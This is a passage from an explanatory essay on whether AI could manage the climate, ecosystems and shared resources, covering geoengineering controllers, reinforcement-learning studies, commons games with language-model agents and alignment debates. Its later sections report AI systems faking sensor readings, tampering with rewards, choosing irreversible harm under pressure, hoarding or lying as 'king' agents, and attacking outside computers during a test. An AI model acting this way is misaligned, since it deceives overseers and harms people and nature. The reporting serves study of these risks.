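Four injection rates can't hold temperature and rainfall steady in every region, as expected from Ashby's law. The haze has no sunlight to reflect during the polar night, so the controller met its yearly targets by making polar summers too cold to offset winters that stayed too warm. Arctic sea ice in September, its yearly minimum, covered a larger area than in 2020. Total rainfall fell below its 2020 level because less sunlight means less evaporation. Regional rainfall also changed, but with only one simulation, Kravitz and colleagues could not distinguish those changes from chance.

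Adding a target for tropical rain is possible, but each new target generally needs another independent control, such as a different latitude or season. Haze also wouldn't stop carbon dioxide from dissolving in the sea and making it more acidic, and ocean acidification is already past its planetary boundary. Countries would still have to agree on a target temperature.

### If the injections stop

Suppose current policies lead to 2.8°C of warming and geoengineering holds it at 1.5°C with a haze in the stratosphere. Masking the other 1.3°C would take about 13 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, at the rate of cooling in Kravitz's simulation. If a war or an economic collapse ended the flights, the haze would fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, but the carbon dioxide would remain.

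Land and the upper ocean respond within a few years, and the deep ocean much more slowly. If 70 per cent of the response has a time constant of four years, that part alone brings back about 0.8°C of warming in the first decade (1.3 × 0.7 × (1 − e^−2.5)). The world has recently been warming by about a quarter of a degree per decade.

In *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management* (2013), Jones and colleagues compared 11 climate models, and all of them showed rapid warming when the intervention stopped suddenly. Trisos and colleagues estimated in 2018 that species in a typical place would then have to move more than 10 km a year to stay in the same climate, faster than most plants and many animals could manage.

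The same year, Parker and Irvine argued in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* that a sudden stop would be fairly easy to avoid. The haze takes months to thin, several countries could keep spare aircraft, and everyone would have a strong reason to restart. This argument is convincing for a technical failure or an attack on one base, but less so for the worldwide breakdown that geoengineering would supposedly help prevent.

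A wrong temperature setting would be much easier to correct than the decision to start the injections. If people distrusted the AI, they could disconnect it and continue the injections, since a technician could calculate Kravitz's corrections by hand. But they could not safely end the injections quickly. Letting the masked 1.3°C return at today's pace of warming would take about fifty years, unless people removed carbon dioxide from the air in the meantime.

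### Reinforcement learning in a model world

A controller might also manage the causes of warming, which means steering the economy. Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, gave this job to a learning system in a very small model with three variables:

| Variable | What changes it | Limit |
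|---|---|---|
| Excess carbon in the air | Fossil fuels add to it, and about 2% disappears each year | Below 345 billion tonnes |
| World economic output | Grows by 3% a year, minus climate damage | Above $40 trillion a year |
| Knowledge of renewable energy | Use adds to it, and about 2% fades each year | None |

Climate damage reduces growth by 0.00857 percentage points for every billion tonnes of excess carbon, so growth stops at about 350 billion tonnes, just beyond the limit. At each step, the system could halve the basic growth rate, support renewables through taxes or subsidies, do both, or do neither.

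The system began by choosing actions at random. A neural network estimated the value of each action in each state, and training adjusted the estimate towards the reward just received plus 96 per cent of the best value available at the next step. The system thus learned to choose actions with lower immediate rewards when they led to larger rewards later. Training took an hour or two on a laptop.

The system found paths that stayed within both limits, although an earlier study using another method had concluded that this was impossible. It first both slowed growth and supported renewables, then switched mainly to supporting renewables before the economy fell too far. Eventually, renewables were so cheap that the model world stayed safe without further management.

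The outcome depended on the reward. When Strnad and colleagues rewarded distance from the limits, the trained system always steered toward the renewable future. When they instead gave one point for each step within the limits, it sometimes steered toward a fossil-fuel economy close to the edge, which needed permanent management and could no longer be brought back to the safe region. Both outcomes earned the maximum score under this second reward, so training did not favor the better one.

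A second model had seven variables, including population and temperature, and simulated up to 500 years because some paths that looked stable crossed a limit much later. At first, the AI often did nothing between years 20 and 60 and crossed the carbon limit after year 100. With more training, it learned to act early. It still performed surprisingly well when it could observe only population, capital and knowledge of renewables, although its rewards were still based on the model's true state. But random errors in its observations could ruin its performance, and a real controller's observations would contain many errors.

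Both models have a single decision-maker for the whole world, so they leave out the collective action problem. Strnad and colleagues were interested in the policies the system discovered and did not propose to let it govern, so its role was advisory. In *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (2024), Rudd-Jones and colleagues put several learning agents into a similar model. The agents regularly reached a good future when they shared goals, but rarely when their goals were opposed. A 2025 paper from the same group, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis*, proposes extending this approach to more realistic climate simulations and lists choosing the rewards and validating the solutions among the unsolved problems.

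### Warnings of tipping points

A controller would be more likely to avoid a tipping point if it had advance warning. Many systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. For example, if a patch of ocean used to lose half of any unusual warmth within a month and now loses only a fifth, the current that feeds it may be weakening.

In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (2021), Bury and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated systems approaching a threshold, then tested it on data from systems outside its training set, including records of abrupt changes in the ancient climate. The network was generally better than older statistical methods at distinguishing a real approach to a threshold from ordinary fluctuations.

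As with missile warnings, false alarms remain a problem because real cases are rare. Suppose software watches 100 ecosystems, two of which are close to a threshold. If it detects 90 per cent of real approaches and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others, it will raise about ten false alarms for every two true ones. It may also miss a forest that one extreme drought pushes past its threshold, because there would be no gradual slowing to detect.

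Predicting when a system will collapse is harder still. In 2023 Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated from sea temperatures that the Atlantic overturning circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, most probably between 2025 and 2095. Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of method to different datasets and assumptions and got dates from 2050 to 8065. A controller that started geoengineering in response to a false alarm could commit the world to it for decades.

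### Why ecosystems are harder to control than temperature

Chaos is less of an obstacle than people often suppose. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until a detailed weather forecast is useless after about two weeks, but Kravitz's controller needed only the average response to more haze, which is much steadier than the weather.

Missing data are a more serious obstacle, particularly data on living things. In *How Many Species Are There on Earth and in the Ocean?* (2011), Mora and colleagues estimated that scientists had yet to describe 86 per cent of all species on Earth, and 91 per cent of those in the ocean. Nobody can track how most of these species affect one another. Machine-learning systems also work best in conditions similar to those in their training data, and carbon dioxide was probably last this high about three million years ago. Physical equations help predict how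 air will behave in a hotter world, but ecologists have no equally reliable equations for forests.

A superintelligence might learn much more from the existing data and design better experiments on single lakes or islands. It would still have to wait for some of the evidence, because the Southern Ocean takes decades to respond fully to cooling. It also could not test a policy for the whole planet on a second Earth first.

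Biosphere 2 was an attempt to manage a small copy of the biosphere. In 1991 eight volunteers were sealed inside the 1.3-hectare complex in Arizona, which had its own rainforest, farm and miniature ocean. Within 16 months oxygen had fallen from 21 to about 14 per cent of the air, and the managers had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were consuming the oxygen, but the cause was hard to find because the concrete absorbed much of the carbon dioxide they gave off. All the pollinating insects died, along with 19 of the 25 species of vertebrates. In *Biosphere 2 and Biodiversity* (1996), Cohen and Tilman concluded that nobody yet knew how to build a system that does for people what natural ecosystems do for free.

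## Experiments with AI managing people who share resources

Managing the planet would also mean managing people, who, unlike air and oceans, can study a manager's rules and look for ways around them. Researchers have tested AI managers on small groups of people playing games for a few pounds, and have also let AI agents share a resource with each other.

### A rule that won votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues asked whether an AI could design a way of sharing money that people would vote for. Groups of four played a version of the public goods game online. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three received a fixed amount each, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group. Whatever players put into a common fund grew by 60 per cent, and a program then divided it among them.

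Suppose one player has 10 coins, the other three have 2 each, and everyone gives everything. The fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6. An equal split returns 6.4 to each player, so the rich player ends with less than they started with. If players instead get back 1.6 times what they gave, the rich player receives 16 and the others 3.2, so everyone gains but the inequality remains. A third rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that each player gave. It also returns 6.4 each here, but nothing to a player who gives nothing. In the experiments, poor players quickly learned to give under this rule, while the rich player's contributions stayed flat.

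To find a better rule, the team trained neural networks to imitate people who had played earlier games. An AI then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. Its rule resembled the third one, but it returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half their coins. Real people played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again for more money.

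| Rival to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal split | 66.2% |
| Return in proportion to coins given | 60.8% |
| Return in proportion to share of own coins given | 54.5% |
| Rule from an AI trained on purely self-interested players | 57.2% |
| People trained as referees | 62.4% |

The third rule was the closest competitor. In the most unequal groups, the AI's rule got 47.4 per cent of the votes against it, which is not a clear difference. The fourth rival rule, in unequal groups, paid mostly the three poor players, who had three of the four votes. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone suffered, including the poor players. A manager evidently needs a realistic model of how people behave.

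The human referees had practised for only about an hour, so beating them was a modest achievement. The players also didn't know which referee was an AI. Koster and colleagues write that their results do not support "AI government" and that elected people should decide whether to adopt such a rule. The AI in their experiment designed a policy, which makes it closer to an adviser than a ruler.

### A pool that can run dry

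The fund in that game started afresh every round, unlike a fishery. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, used a pool that players could exhaust. It began with 200 units, its maximum. Each round, a manager program handed out units to four players, who chose how many to return and kept the rest. Returned units grew by 40 per cent, and an empty pool never recovered. If the manager handed out all 200 units, the players had to return about 143 to refill the pool and could keep the other 57.

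The team compared an AI manager with three simple rules, testing each with 40 groups for up to 40 rounds. The equal rule gave every player the same number of units, the proportional rule gave units according to what each player had returned in the last round, and the mixed rule averaged the two.

| Manager | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rule | 5% | 5% |
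| Mixed rule | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional rule | 60% | 0% |
| AI | 65% | Over a third |

The equal rule usually failed because players could keep everything and still receive a full share next time. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing even once never received anything again. Games often ended with a single player, who had good reason to look after the pool because nobody else was using it.

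Players under the AI kept about 150 per cent more in total than players under the proportional rule, and shared it more equally. When the pool was low, the AI favoured players who returned a lot and cut off those who returned nothing, though usually for only one to five rounds before making a generous offer to bring them back. As the pool filled, the AI shared resources more evenly.

The researchers then tried to write this behaviour as a formula. They gave the equal rule a weight of (*R*/200)^22, where *R* is the number of units in the pool, and gave the remaining weight to the proportional rule. The equal rule's weight is about 10 per cent with 180 units and about 80 per cent with 198. In a new experiment, players earned about as much under this formula as under the AI, and their earnings were more equal. Players later earned more under a retrained AI than under the formula, but their earnings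 were less equal.

Players thought the formula was fairer and easier to understand than the AI, and would have preferred to play with it again. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the AI, because the researchers explained how the formula worked but told players only that the AI aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. A government would have similar difficulty explaining a neural network to its citizens.

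People could therefore run the improved system without AI once AI had helped them find it. Part of the lesson was old, since the villages Ostrom studied had long used penalties that started small.

The experiment left out one of the main difficulties of a fishery, which is that a skipper can take fish without asking. In the game, the manager owned the pool and handed out each share. All four players also shared one pool. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) describes it as an open question whether a learned manager can sustain cooperation when people exchange resources locally, through overlapping and unequal networks.

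### AI agents sharing a lake

If each country had its own AI to manage its fishing, the AIs would have to cooperate with one another. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could do this in a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of the same model shared a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, they privately chose their catches, then saw what everyone had taken and discussed it. The remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tonnes, so the five copies could each take 10 tonnes a month forever. Other versions of the simulation used a pasture and a polluted river.

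Most models exhausted the resource, often in the first month. The best, GPT-4o, made it last 12 months in 53 per cent of runs, and Claude 3 Opus did so in 47 per cent. GPT-4o's figure fell to 33 per cent when the researchers added a newcomer told to care only about its own profit. Agents did much better when the prompt reminded them what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, which suggests that many had failed to think ahead.

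Those models are now obsolete, and later results are better. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), groups of four equal agents running GPT-5 or o3 preserved a shared pool for all 12 rounds in every run. But Borah's game is easier because each agent also earns a share of whatever remains in the pool. An agent that takes a unit gains 1 point but immediately loses 0.75, so the temptation is only a quarter as strong as it would be without that loss. GPT-4o also preserved the pool in every run, so the rules of the game probably explain much of the improvement.

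Borah then made one agent a "king", who chose last and could take everything the others had left. The results changed sharply:

| Model | Runs that survived with four equals | Runs that survived with a king | Runs that survived with a king who could lie about the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The experiment did not test a well-designed AI ruler, because the king was a player trying to earn points rather than a manager trained to protect the pool. It does show, though with only five runs of each kind, that a model's good behaviour among equals is poor evidence of how it will behave when nothing limits it. The leader's character made a similar difference in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), where one set of groups survived every run under a leader fixed as prosocial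 and none under a leader fixed as competitive.

Models that reason more don't necessarily cooperate better. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that in a public goods game where players could enforce norms, traditional language models cooperated about as well as people, while models trained to reason often failed to sustain cooperation. In the basic game, a player earns the most by keeping their money, and a model that reasons well may be more likely to work this out.

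*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) is the closest thing to a rerun of GovSim with newer models. Rehm used eight models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, but none of the strongest then available. Each of five agents needed 7 units of fish a round to survive. In some runs, agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them.

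When fish were plentiful, 75 per cent of groups with laws lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving, compared with 52.5 per cent of groups without laws. This difference could be due to chance once we allow for the number of comparisons Rehm made. When the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units a round for agents who needed 35, 2.5 per cent of groups with laws lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving, and no groups without laws did.

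Four agents could have lived on 28 units, and the agents often proposed laws to expel somebody. But across all the lakes, they passed only 1.6 per cent of the expulsion laws whose preview named who would be expelled. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start raised its success rate on the shrinking lake to 27.5 per cent, mostly because agents shared the reserve and expelled nobody. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised the rate to 15 per cent, though that increase may again be due to chance.

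The votes were also easy to sway. In a separate test under the worst scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 91 per cent of the time after reading a sentence about duty to the community, but only 2.5 per cent of the time after reading one about self-interest. Whoever writes the prompt for such an agent therefore has a lot of influence over what it will sacrifice and for whom.

### Helping people agree

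AI can also leave the decision to people and help them find common ground. In Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, an AI called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, mediated between small groups in Britain on subjects such as Brexit, immigration and climate change. It works as follows:

1. Each person writes an opinion.
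2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system picks the one with the broadest support.
4. People criticise it, and the system drafts a revised version.

The experiments had 5,734 participants, according to the abstract on DeepMind's website. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in about 56 per cent of comparisons. Groups were less divided after using the system, but not after just sharing opinions.

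Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the relationships between people in a debate, because these are part of democratic participation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that few studies have tested how well language models do this work.

The volunteers gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, which is a bigger limitation for environmental treaties. Diplomats are good at finding wording that everyone will accept, and Saudi Arabia's delegates at Antalya could probably have found some on fossil fuels. It would have been vague, because a precise version would have cost somebody money. The Habermas Machine could still help where people think they disagree more than they do, which may be common within countries.

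Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, simulated climate negotiations in which choices have costs. Their model, RICE-N, extends an economic model by Nordhaus. Learning agents represent the world's regions, and each tries to benefit its own region while emissions from all regions warm the planet. Dai (2023), in *Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations*, says the model has 27 agents and proposes conducting the talks through existing trade groups.

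RICE-N lets researchers test treaty designs and look for loopholes before diplomats use them. In the sample negotiation supplied with it, however, pairs of regions agree on minimum emissions cuts, and the software then prevents them from choosing smaller ones. The simulation can show what a treaty would achieve if countries kept to it, but that version leaves out the enforcement problem that Barrett thought kept treaties small.

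### Why Hayek thought planning would fail

Economists debated whether anyone could manage a whole economy long before computers existed. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not plan rationally. Without a market, he argued, machines and land would have no prices, so planners could not tell which way of making something used up less of value. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything left over.

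Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that planners lack the facts they need. Much useful knowledge is local and short-lived, such as a shipper's knowledge that a steamer is about to sail half empty. Nobody could collect all of it in one office before it went out of date. Prices let people use such knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and factories around the world use less of it without needing to know about the mine.

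Hayek's argument is a strong one against planning every detail of an economy, but it applies less to planetary systems. Prices only reflect costs that somebody has to pay. Nobody had to pay for the damage that burning coal did to the climate, so the price of coal gave people no reason to limit that damage. A manager who caps emissions and lets firms trade permits, as America did with sulphur, needs to know roughly how much the atmosphere can bear, but not which factory can cut emissions most cheaply. Hayek's argument is therefore a reason for an AI to manage a few totals and leave the rest to people.

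Chile tried a more ambitious kind of management between 1971 and 1973. Salvador Allende's socialist government had nationalised much of industry and invited the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help run it. His Project Cybersyn connected factories to the capital by telex, a network for sending typed messages. Factories would send in figures on output, supplies and absent workers, and a computer program would check them for unusual changes. It would first alert the factory's own managers, who had local knowledge, and would alert higher officials only if the managers failed to fix the problem in time.

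Cybersyn's best-known success came during a truck owners' strike in October 1972, when officials used its telex network to find out which roads were open and where goods were running short, and directed the remaining trucks. The network could not settle the conflict between the government and the truck owners. The software was still unfinished when a military coup ended the project in September 1973. Cybersyn therefore provides little evidence about whether computers can plan an economy, though it shows that fast messages can help a government through an emergency.

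### Has computing solved the problem?

Lange thought computers had settled the debate. In a 1967 essay, he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell argued in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993) that computers could balance the supplies of millions of products quickly enough to plan a modern economy. Since then, phones, satellites and electronic payments have begun to record much of the local knowledge that Hayek thought would never reach a central office. Walmart and Amazon plan the movement of vast numbers of goods, mostly without internal markets, although they rely on outside prices.

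One good answer from defenders of Hayek is that people partly form their preferences by choosing. The economist James Buchanan argued in 1982 that there is no finished list of wants for a planner to discover, because people find out what they want when they face a real choice. A family may not know how much beef it would give up for the climate until beef costs twice as much, and until then a planner has no answer to find, however much computing power it has.

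Koster and colleagues provide some evidence against a strong version of this. Their imitation players correctly predicted how real people would respond to the new formula, although nobody in the training data had played under it. But players in that game only had to choose a number, and predicting how people will respond to foods or jobs that nobody has invented is a much larger task.

The second answer is that people misreport their preferences when they benefit from it. Suppose three towns are deciding whether to clean a river for 90 units of money, split equally. A clean river is worth 60 to the first town, 35 to the second and 10 to the third. After paying 30 each, the first two would gain 30 and 5, and the third would lose 20. The total gain is 15, so the project is worthwhile. But if a planner asks the towns for their figures, the third can claim it would lose 40. The reported total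 then falls to −5, and the planner cancels the project.

The economist Edward Clarke proposed a remedy in 1971. Any town whose answer changes the decision pays a tax equal to what the others lose from the change. If the third town lies and stops the project, the others lose 35, so it pays 35 to avoid a loss of 20. It does better by telling the truth. The first town's honest answer also changes the decision, because without it the others' total would be −15. It pays 15 and is still 15 better off.

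The remedy has two drawbacks. The tax generally can't go back to the towns, because that could give them a new reason to lie. The honest third town also ends up 20 worse off than if it had never taken part. A national government can make the town take part, but a country in the same position would refuse to sign the treaty. The other countries could offer to compensate it, but it would then have a reason to exaggerate its losses again.

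In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general version of this for a buyer and a seller. If neither knows what the deal is worth to the other, and either can walk away, no rules can ensure that every worthwhile deal happens unless somebody outside pays a subsidy. The proof holds however intelligent the designer of the rules is. A superintelligence could get around it only by learning the true values without asking, for example by studying how each side had behaved, but governments that knew this would have a reason to disguise their behaviour too.

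### From players to states

Some of these results could carry over to countries. A climate fund could use a formula like the one Koster and colleagues found. When money was short, it would pay countries mostly according to what they had contributed, and it would pay them more evenly when there was plenty. If a country broke its promises, the fund could suspend it for a year or two and then invite it back, which leaves less resentment than permanent exclusion. Negotiators could test such a fund on volunteers or in a simulation like RICE-N, and would not need to give any AI the power to run it.

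The AI's skill at managing players would be harder to transfer to countries. The 2025 study collected data from 4,952 people, all in Britain or the United States, and researchers could run the game again whenever they wanted more. An AI trained on the history of countries would have far less to learn from, because there are only about two hundred of them and their shared history can't be rerun. A country's behaviour may also change completely after an election.

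States also control most of what a planetary manager would need to ration. Players in the experiment had no coins until the manager gave them some, which they could then keep, but Saudi Arabia already has its oil and Brazil its forest. A manager could withhold money or market access from them, but only if other countries had first agreed to supply the money or close their markets.

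## Whether an AI in charge would protect people and nature

The fourth premise is that if countries did agree to supply the money, close the markets and let an AI direct both, the handover would not create a danger as great as the collapse it prevents. That depends largely on how the AI would treat people and nature once it was hard to stop.

### Lovelock's case for trusting the machines

The most hopeful answer came from James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed in the 1970s that living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps the Earth fit for life. He called it Gaia, after the Greek goddess of the Earth. In *Novacene* (2019), which he published around his hundredth birthday, he predicted an age in which electronic beings far more intelligent than people would run the planet. His argument has six steps:

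1. The Sun is slowly getting hotter. It gives out about 20 per cent more heat than it did 3.5 billion years ago.
2. Living things have kept the Earth cool anyway, mainly by taking carbon dioxide out of the air.
3. AI systems will soon design their own successors, which will think thousands of times faster than people.
4. Too much heat would destroy these machines as well as people.
5. Machines could not keep the planet cool by themselves.
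6. They will therefore preserve the living world, including people, for their own sake.

Some theory supports the second step. In *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, Appleyard, the journalist who helped write the book, describes Daisyworld, a computer model that Lovelock and Andrew Watson built in 1983. Only black and white daisies grow on this imaginary planet. When it gets too hot, the white ones spread and cool it by reflecting light. When it gets too cold, the black ones spread and warm it by absorbing light. The temperature stays steady even though no daisy is trying to control it.

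Lovelock's argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to give the machines good values. Machines that depended on the planet would have a strong reason not to wreck it, however little they cared about people and other life.

The fifth step is the weakest. Lovelock's example, given in the NZ Herald, is a conifer that stays cooler than a slate roof on a hot day because water evaporates from it. But on Daisyworld, white paint would cool the planet just as well as white daisies if something kept adjusting the amount. Kravitz's controller did much the same in a simulation, using three short equations to adjust a sulphur haze. Lovelock's machines would probably use geoengineering too, according to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, and the better it worked, the less they would need forests. Tom Chivers, reviewing the book for UnHerd, asked what would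 stop such powerful machines from removing the atmosphere or turning the whole Earth into computer parts.

Machines can also stand much more heat than people. *What Can We Learn from James Lovelock's latest book Novacene*, an article for Earth Day, reports that Lovelock expected warming to become irreversible if the Earth's temperature reached 47°C, though he thought the threshold might be much lower. The average is now about 15°C. Another 5°C would be a disaster for farms and forests, but computer chips routinely run at over 60°C. If machines kept the planet cool only for their own sake, they might therefore not act until long after the damage was done.

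Even machines that relied on plants and algae to cool the planet might not need people, who warm it by burning coal. Lovelock suggested that the machines might exhibit live humans as people now exhibit plants at Kew Gardens. Such an exhibit would require only a few hundred of the world's eight billion people.

AI's need for the living world might not last. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an extract adapted from the book, Lovelock (2020) wrote that the machines will need the organic world "initially at least". In the book, he also considers that they might leave the Earth, or replace plants with electronic light collectors and let the oxygen decline. Americans kept about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 because farms and cities depended on them. By 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over the work, only about 3 million remained.

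Today's language models don't consistently rate living things as useful, although Lovelock expected his machines to find them so. In *Bioalignment*, Northen and Wang (2026) gave ten models 50 engineering problems, such as finding a light material stronger than carbon fibre. Each problem came with three natural sources of ideas, such as the club of the mantis shrimp, and three artificial ones, such as computer simulation. The models estimated how likely each source was to lead to something better than the best existing technology. Three models rated the natural sources clearly higher, including Claude Opus 4.5, which rated them 22 percentage points higher. The other seven were roughly neutral or favoured the artificial sources, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did by 14 points.

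This is only weak evidence about how an AI would treat nature, since an engineer can admire a shrimp's club and still build over the reef where it lives. Claude Opus 4.5 also helped write the questions.

### When an AI pursues a score

An AI with no interests of its own, pursuing only the goal people gave it, could still do harm because people rarely state a goal completely. Russell (2019), a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagined a superintelligent system that is told to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level and concludes that the solution is to get rid of all humans.

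Suppose an agent starts work when the air holds 426 ppm of carbon dioxide. After 30 years, it earns one point for each ppm drop in the average reading from the world's monitoring stations. The table ranks six plans by score, using rough, invented figures.

| Plan | Real level (ppm) | Reading (ppm) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the stations report 280 ppm while emissions continue | 500 | 280 | 146 |
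| Kill everyone | 380 | 380 | 46 |
| Ban fossil fuels overnight and cause a famine | 395 | 395 | 31 |
| Cover grassland and farmland with fast-growing trees | 415 | 415 | 11 |
| Replace fossil fuels as fast as people can adapt | 440 | 440 | −14 |
| Do nothing | 500 | 500 | −74 |

The plan most people would want ranks fifth, with a score below zero because carbon dioxide keeps rising until emissions are very low. Killing everyone scores higher than a ban on fossil fuels because forests would also grow back on abandoned farms.

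An AI scored on environmental readings could easily do well by falsifying them, since changing a number is much less work than changing the atmosphere. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) calls this measurement tampering, which means interfering with the sensors or data that measure a system's performance. An agent could also change the program that calculates its score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical agent that is supposed to learn whether people want rocks or diamonds, but finds that it gets more reward by rewriting its own reward and avoiding correction. Some Chinese officials similarly hid pollution before automatic monitors were introduced.

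An obvious fix, subtracting 1,000 points if anybody dies, would put the famine and the killing at the bottom of the table, provided the agent can't falsify the death figures too. But the tree plantations would still score higher than the plan people wanted, and they would destroy most of the world's grassland. Each exception rules out only a disaster that somebody has already thought of. GoTranscript's *Stuart Russell on AI's Future* records a similar example, in which a chemical reaction reverses ocean acidification very efficiently but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. If people tell the machine to spare the oxygen, a side effect of the reaction poisons the fish.

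Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to let people correct them. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has an 80 per cent chance of benefiting people by 10 units and a 20 per cent chance of harming them by 30. If it acts at once, the expected value is 2 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30). If it asks first and people reject the plan whenever it would harm them, the expected value is 8 (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0).

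Asking people to approve the machine's plans works less well when they are poor judges. If they wrongly approve or reject plans more than about 43 per cent of the time, the machine does better by not asking. People could easily be wrong that often about plans for a planet, because those who approve a plan for the Southern Ocean would not see its full effects for decades. The benefit of asking also shrinks as the machine's confidence in its plan grows, even if the plan is wrong.

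### Adding ecosystems to the goal

Some researchers want AI's aims to include nature explicitly. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, calls for "planet-centered" AI and cites studies finding that only 16 to 26 per cent of AI ethics guidelines explicitly address non-human life or the environment. She wants designers to treat the health and limits of ecosystems as constraints from the start. Before building a planet-centered system, they would identify everyone and everything it is likely to affect, explain how it is meant to help, and compare it with doing the job without AI.

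Her example of what can go wrong is software that detects poachers and plans ranger patrols. If its managers judge it by the number of poachers caught, it may look successful while the poachers become more violent and villagers who feel watched stop cooperating. Donors may then move money from village projects to enforcement. Attacks on rangers become a reason for more force, and it gets harder to return to gentler methods that might have protected the animals for longer.

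Pérez-Ortiz thinks automated decisions are brittle when people disagree about the aim and nobody fully understands the causes. She would use AI to explore possible futures and leave the choice to people. She does not claim that AI could control planetary systems, and her proposal gives little support for putting it in charge of them.

If the AI's goal includes ecosystems, somebody also has to decide how much they count. Suppose a dam would bring people 100 units of benefit and do 40 units of damage to a river. An AI that gives each unit of damage a weight of 2 would build the dam, because the damage would count as 80. With a weight of 3, the damage would count as 120 and the AI wouldn't build it. Nobody can determine the right weight by collecting more data about the river. A strict rule against causing extinctions would avoid the need for weights, but protecting one rare snail species could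 then leave a poor region without electricity. Pérez-Ortiz would show people the trade-offs without combining them into one score. This is more honest, but people would still have to choose.

Protecting individual animals can also conflict with protecting species and ecosystems. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI should weigh human prosperity against the flourishing of animals and the conservation of ecosystems. New Zealand is trying to kill all of its wild rats, stoats and possums to save its native birds. An AI might stop the killing to prevent each animal's suffering, or speed it up to preserve species.

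*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that an economy devoted to endless growth will produce AI that pursues growth, whatever its designers intend. This is overstated, since developers don't reward their systems for raising national income. But they build what customers pay for, and oil companies pay for help finding oil. The paper proposes aligning the economy with human wellbeing and sustainability first. People would have to do that through the institutions that, according to the second premise, cannot act in time.

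### How today's systems behave

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) gives a reason to doubt that language models would behave like Russell's climate machine. He argues that living things have drives because they must keep themselves alive, whereas a language model gets its goals from the user's prompt. It has also absorbed human values along with the knowledge in human writing. On this view, a model asked to lower carbon dioxide would interpret the request as ruling out killing people, even if the user didn't say so.

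This is a good reply to the fear that an AI would misunderstand its instructions. Whether it would act on what it understands is a separate question. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, gave models 22 decisions in which one option did irreversible harm for a short-term gain. They repeated the test at six levels of pressure. Qwen3-30B, an open model with no special training for the test, gave these results:

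| Pressure in the prompt | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A performance target | 0% |
| One measure as the only goal | 9% |
| A threat to decommission the model | 14% |
| An order to ignore side effects | 64% |
| Maximum pressure | 77% |

Extra training on material about the shared interests of people, nature and AI reduced the last figure to between 5 and 32 per cent. Surprisingly, the heaviest version of the training was the least effective.

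In a similar test of 21 widely available models, two leading models never chose the harmful option, while the worst chose it about 93 per cent of the time, averaged across the levels of pressure. Northen and Wang conclude that most of the models care about nature only superficially. This is hard to establish because ten of the 21 gave no usable rating of how much they cared.

The exact figures are also unreliable. Each test ran only once, and updating the software that ran Qwen lowered its average rate of harmful choices from 25 to 20 per cent. Claude models helped to write the scenarios and were also among the best performers. But the large effect of the prompt makes Heylighen's argument less comforting. If a model takes its goals from the prompt, it may obey a manager who tells it to meet a target and ignore side effects.

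Some AI agents have exceeded their instructions. In August 2026, OpenAI and METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, published reports on OpenAI agents that had gone beyond a test and attacked another company's computers. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of outside organisations.

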